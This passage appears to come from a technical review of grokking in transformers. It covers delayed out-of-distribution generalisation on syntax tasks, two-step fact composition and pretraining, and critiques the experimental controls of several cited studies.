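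On all three tasks, accuracy on the out-of-distribution set kept rising long after accuracy on in-domain validation examples had levelled off. At the best depth, average accuracy on tense inflection rose from below 50%, at the point where earlier studies would have stopped, to a little under 80% at the end of training. Accuracy on question formation, described earlier, rose more. The runs on brackets lasted 400,000 steps instead of 300,000.

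A saturated in-domain validation set is a stricter control than saturated training accuracy. A network that has only fitted its training set may have memorised it, and still has something to learn about the source of those examples. Once accuracy on new examples from the same source has also saturated, validation accuracy has finished catching up with training accuracy, so that process can't explain a later improvement on data from other sources.

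The control is limited because the loss can keep falling after validation accuracy is perfect. The flat training loss that Murty and colleagues report doesn't rule out a small fall. Qin and colleagues also plot the training loss, and in their runs on the original question data, out-of-distribution accuracy was 0% in every run when that loss converged and only later began to rise. Guessing among the four possible auxiliaries would score about 25%, so these networks were consistently applying the word-order rule.

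### Depths that rarely generalise

In Murty and colleagues' English tasks, most seeds succeeded at intermediate network depths, while very shallow and very deep networks succeeded rarely or never. They counted a seed as successful if its out-of-distribution accuracy ever passed 80%.

Training loss ended at about the same level at every depth, so these failures count against the poor-optimisation claim if "poorly optimised" means a high training loss. Weight size doesn't explain the failures either. Weights grew at every depth, and the shallow networks, which never generalised, ended with the largest weights after adjusting for depth. A measure of how closely a network's internal computation follows a tree was highest at the depth that generalised best.

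Poor tuning in a broader sense remains possible. Murty and colleagues tried three learning rates and found that the highest, 0.0001, worked best throughout. They did not try a higher one, and a rate that suits a six-layer model may not suit one with two or ten layers.

Murty and colleagues also argue that earlier researchers found no structural generalisation in transformers because they stopped training too early or chose unsuitable depths. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found another reason. The earlier studies trained networks only to produce the output sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every word, including those in the input sentence. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, with five seeds each and up to 300,000 steps. Nearly all the networks reached close to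 100% in-domain accuracy, but only predicting every word led to high out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks, so training for longer is not enough.

They tested whether the failed objectives would work on question formation with other architectures, varying the depth from 2 to 16 layers, the number of attention heads and the width. The best result was an average of 60%, compared with 76% for predicting every word. A badly chosen architecture is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failures, but they report no similar search over learning rates or optimisers.

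This result also reveals a gap in the in-domain control. In half of the training examples, the network has to copy a sentence instead of turning it into a question, and these examples do include sentences with a clause between subject and verb. Qin and colleagues' validation set contains only questions. Better predictions of the verbs in copied sentences would lower the training loss without affecting validation accuracy, and might push the network towards the structural rule. Plotting the loss on those verbs separately would show whether it keeps falling slightly after the average loss has flattened.

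### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for each rule inside the networks during training. They switched off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and left the other weights unchanged. To find a structural subnetwork, they used 100 examples from the out-of-distribution set to choose which of the 48 heads to keep. To find a word-order subnetwork, they chose heads that did well on the training data and badly on those 100 examples.

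The word-order subnetwork appeared around step 6,000. By about step 9,000, a structural subnetwork scored 100% on the out-of-distribution set, while the full network scored 5%. Both subnetworks remained detectable for most of the remaining training, even after the full network had moved towards the structural rule.

Using test examples to choose heads could create the rule instead of finding it. Two controls make this unlikely. The method failed on networks with random weights, and it found no structural subnetwork in networks whose training data included examples that only the word-order rule gets right. However, in networks with one head per layer, the search found neither rule, although the full networks generalised about as well as the others.

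The networks were therefore able to apply the structural rule long before they did so consistently. Like the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, this is evidence of a change that accuracy doesn't show. It is also compatible with a version of the accuracy-threshold claim. If both rules contribute to the choice of the first word, the answer changes only when the structural contribution becomes larger, so a gradual shift in the balance could look like a late jump. Plotting the difference between the logits of the two competing auxiliaries would test this.

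When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples for which only the structural rule gives the correct answer, the full network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps. The optimiser could find the rule quickly, so the long delay came from training data that did not favour it clearly enough.

### Training data and unstable runs

Qin and colleagues varied the training sentences while keeping the optimiser and the number of steps fixed. Their main finding concerns *centre-embedded* sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. When they removed all of these from the copying examples, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned the structural rule for questions. When the copying examples were all centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

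When the training data mixed the two kinds of sentence, out-of-distribution accuracy in many runs rose, collapsed and rose again, while training loss and in-domain accuracy stayed steady. In some runs the swings continued even as the learning rate decayed towards zero. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Runs with little instability ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy, while the runs in between kept swinging.

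Stability and generalisation also depended on the variety of sentence structures. With fewer than five distinct structures among the centre-embedded copying examples, networks were stable but memorised those structures. Between five and twenty, runs were unstable, and with fifty or more, they settled on the structural rule.

These swings make it hard to describe late generalisation in language as a single event. An average accuracy of 75% may mean that three quarters of the runs have learned the rule completely, and a run may collapse after first passing 80%. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the two kinds of data. They argue that without this competition, a network learns one of the rules straight away.

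Qin and colleagues' results count against the still-falling-loss claim, since out-of-distribution accuracy rises and falls substantially while the training loss hardly changes. The results also weaken the analogy with arithmetic. Qin and colleagues distinguish a switch between general rules from the original form of grokking, in which a network replaces memorised answers with a rule.

### Chaining two facts

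*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* is closer to the original form because its networks do memorise first. They must combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", to complete "Barack's wife was born in". The researchers invented 2,000 entities and gave each 20 randomly chosen relations to other entities, which produced 40,000 single facts. Training included all the single facts and a random portion of the two-step facts that follow from 95% of them. The rest of those two-step facts formed the in-domain test. Two-step facts built from the other 5% of single facts, which the network had seen only on their own, formed the out-of-distribution test.

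In-domain test accuracy became nearly perfect at roughly 700,000 steps, long after training accuracy had saturated. The model showed no sign of success on the out-of-distribution test even after 2 million steps.

The researchers used *causal tracing* to examine what changed in between. They ran the network on a training example and recorded its internal states. They then changed one input word, such as the first relation, so that the correct answer changed, and recorded the states again. They repeated the original run with a single state replaced by its counterpart from the changed run, and checked whether the network's answer changed. The share of examples in which the answer changed measures how much it depends on that state.

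The researchers applied this to 300 training examples. When training accuracy saturated, the internal state halfway through the network, at the position of the first relation, already represented the linking entity (Michelle, in the example), but the final answer hardly depended on it. Over the following training steps, that dependence grew steadily, and the second relation became easier to read from the state at its own position. They conclude that the network first answered from memory and gradually built the second step of the chain in its upper layers.

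The network answered these examples correctly throughout, so the measurements show a change in how it produced the same answers. This is good evidence that more changed during the delay than how we score the network, but it does not show whether the training loss was still falling.

The final pathway also explains the out-of-distribution failure. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, so the upper layers need their own copy of every fact used in second place. Training doesn't encourage the network to store that copy for facts that appear only on their own. Because this obstacle is structural, further training alone didn't help on the chaining task. When the upper and lower halves shared their weights, the network did eventually succeed on the out-of-distribution test. It also succeeded with ordinary weights on a task that compares two entities' attributes,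 where both facts can be looked up in the same layers.

### The ratio of combined to single facts

The length of the delay depended strongly on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts in the training set. The ratio was 7.2 in the main run. When it was raised to 18, in-domain test accuracy reached 96.7% before training accuracy saturated, nearly eliminating the delay. Changing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not change how fast test accuracy improved relative to training accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size.

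*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* explains the effect by how many facts each solution must store. Memorisation stores all the single-step and two-step facts, while the chained solution needs at most two copies of the single-step facts. With 7.2 two-step facts per single-step fact, memorisation stores about four times as many facts as the chained solution, and with 18 it stores more than nine times as many. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay did shorten the delay before generalisation.

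But the ratio of two-step to single facts in training also determines what share of the possible two-step facts the network is trained on. The 38,000 in-domain single facts combine into about 722,000 two-step facts, because each linking entity has about 19 usable relations. A ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of them, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. Adding entities at a fixed ratio leaves this share unchanged, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the share. Changing the number of relations per entity would separate them. Power and colleagues had already found that the share used for training matters in arithmetic.

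Changing the training data can nearly remove the delay in generalisation without any change to the optimiser. Stronger weight decay also shortens the delay, so training settings contribute too, much as they do in arithmetic tasks.

### Similar curves from different mechanisms

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, question how much one can infer about reasoning from a late rise in accuracy. They used the same kind of two-step task and a transformer whose layers share weights, so that it can combine facts it has seen only separately. To follow its reasoning, they checked whether the linking entity appeared in the middle layers on out-of-distribution questions. They did this with the *logit lens*, which passes an internal state directly through the output layer to see which word it represents.

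They then gave some networks extra two-step examples that paired the out-of-distribution facts with ordinary ones.

| Extra two-step training examples | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Linking entity in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises late and settles after 1 million steps | Recovered consistently by about 300,000 steps |
| Out-of-distribution facts in both places | High within 300,000 steps | Recovered whenever the answer is correct |
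| Out-of-distribution facts in second place only | Rises late, like grokking | Correct answers do not depend on recovering it |

In the first row, training accuracy saturated at about 100,000 steps. The linking entity appeared during the next 200,000 steps, well before the network could reliably use it to answer. The second row has the same reasoning pathway without the long delay. He et al. use the term "fake grokking" for the third row, where the delay occurred but the pathway was absent.

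A follow-up test supports the distinction. The networks were taught 2,000 new facts and asked questions that combined new facts with old ones. Networks with the pathway could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but not as the second. The "fake grokked" networks memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in a form the output layer doesn't decode, so failing to find the linking entity is weaker evidence than finding it. He and colleagues also tested only a few data regimes and one architecture type. Their results still show that a late rise isn't necessary for the reasoning pathway to form. Whether a late rise can happen without the pathway depends on how reliable the lens is, although the follow-up test gives some independent support.

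This means a curve with a real delay may not reflect the mechanism researchers expect. The result also supports the view that the delay often comes from sparse data, since the same pathway formed much sooner when the network saw each fact in both places.

### Pretraining on real text

Language models learn mostly by *pretraining*, in which they predict the next word of a huge body of text, usually going through it about once. Pretraining has no small training set to fit and no matching validation set, so researchers have to construct substitutes for both.

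*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) tracks how language models develop the ability to copy text from earlier in a passage. The pretraining loss falls rapidly early on, but copying improves later and abruptly. Regularisation speeds up or strengthens the improvement, as it does in arithmetic tasks. However, the rapid early fall does not show that the loss has saturated. Copying also affects only some of the words in a text, so the average loss can hide progress on it.

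*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* builds a training and validation split from grammar tests. Each test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The researchers searched the text used for the first 2,000 steps of pretraining for the short phrase that decides each pair, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". They counted pairs with a matching phrase as exposed and the rest as unexposed.

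On five grammatical patterns, models with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on unexposed pairs. A sixth pattern that met the selection criteria had no lag. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long. The models' preference for the correct sentence, measured as a difference in log probabilities, mostly rose over the same steps as accuracy, so the improvement doesn't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong.

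Still, this only loosely resembles grokking. The pretraining loss fell smoothly throughout, so the results are fully compatible with the claim that training loss is still falling when late generalisation occurs. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if that is after the model has learned to get the pair right. Phrases that occur in the text probably contain more common words, which models learn sooner. The random splits don't control for this, but splits matched on word frequency would.

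Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, work at a much larger scale, studying ten saved checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of the model sends a piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues report that different groups of training texts reach a stable loss at different times, and that accuracy on related test questions jumps later. They call this "local" grokking and say explicitly that grokking across the whole training set cannot be found.

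The curves for local grokking are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method of grouping largely determines their shape. Li and colleagues group training texts by the checkpoint from which their loss stays below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value, so each group's loss is flat from then on by definition. They group test questions by the checkpoint from which the model almost always answers them correctly, which guarantees a jump at that point. They then match training groups to test groups by similarity of meaning. The order of the two events still needs explaining, and comparing the matched pairs with randomly matched ones would show whether the lag is longer than expected by chance.

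"Memorised" also has an unusually loose meaning here. When Li and colleagues checked the threshold, they used losses between 1.5 and 2.0 per token (a word or part of a word), which correspond to typical probabilities of only 22% and 14% for the correct token. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint on instructions before testing it, so the test scores partly reflect how well each checkpoint responded to the fine-tuning. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* criticises the study on the same grounds.

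More interestingly, after the loss on a group of texts had stabilised, the model increasingly sent similar texts through similar sequences of experts. There was no such trend between mathematical texts and computer code, so a general change in routing (the choice of experts in each layer) is an unlikely cause. This suggests that a model's internal organisation can keep changing while its loss on the same texts is nearly level. Li and colleagues also report correlations above 0.9 in absolute value between their routing measures and test accuracy, but these come from a handful of checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly over so few points.

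Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had been unsuccessful, and these studies don't overturn that claim. Jeffares and van der Schaar treat the work of Murty and colleagues as an extension of the original idea, in which out-of-distribution accuracy keeps improving after ordinary validation accuracy has levelled off. That description fits the grammar experiments well. The experiments on two-step facts come closer to standard grokking, but they use random, synthetic data.

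However, the absence of standard grokking from pretraining is weak evidence that the underlying process is absent. A model that sees most of its text only once never reaches perfect training accuracy, so the standard definition hardly applies to it. Individual abilities could still appear long after the loss on the relevant text has levelled off. To detect this, researchers would need to choose an ability in advance, measure the loss on the words that depend on it, and save checkpoints often enough to see whether the ability or the loss changes first.
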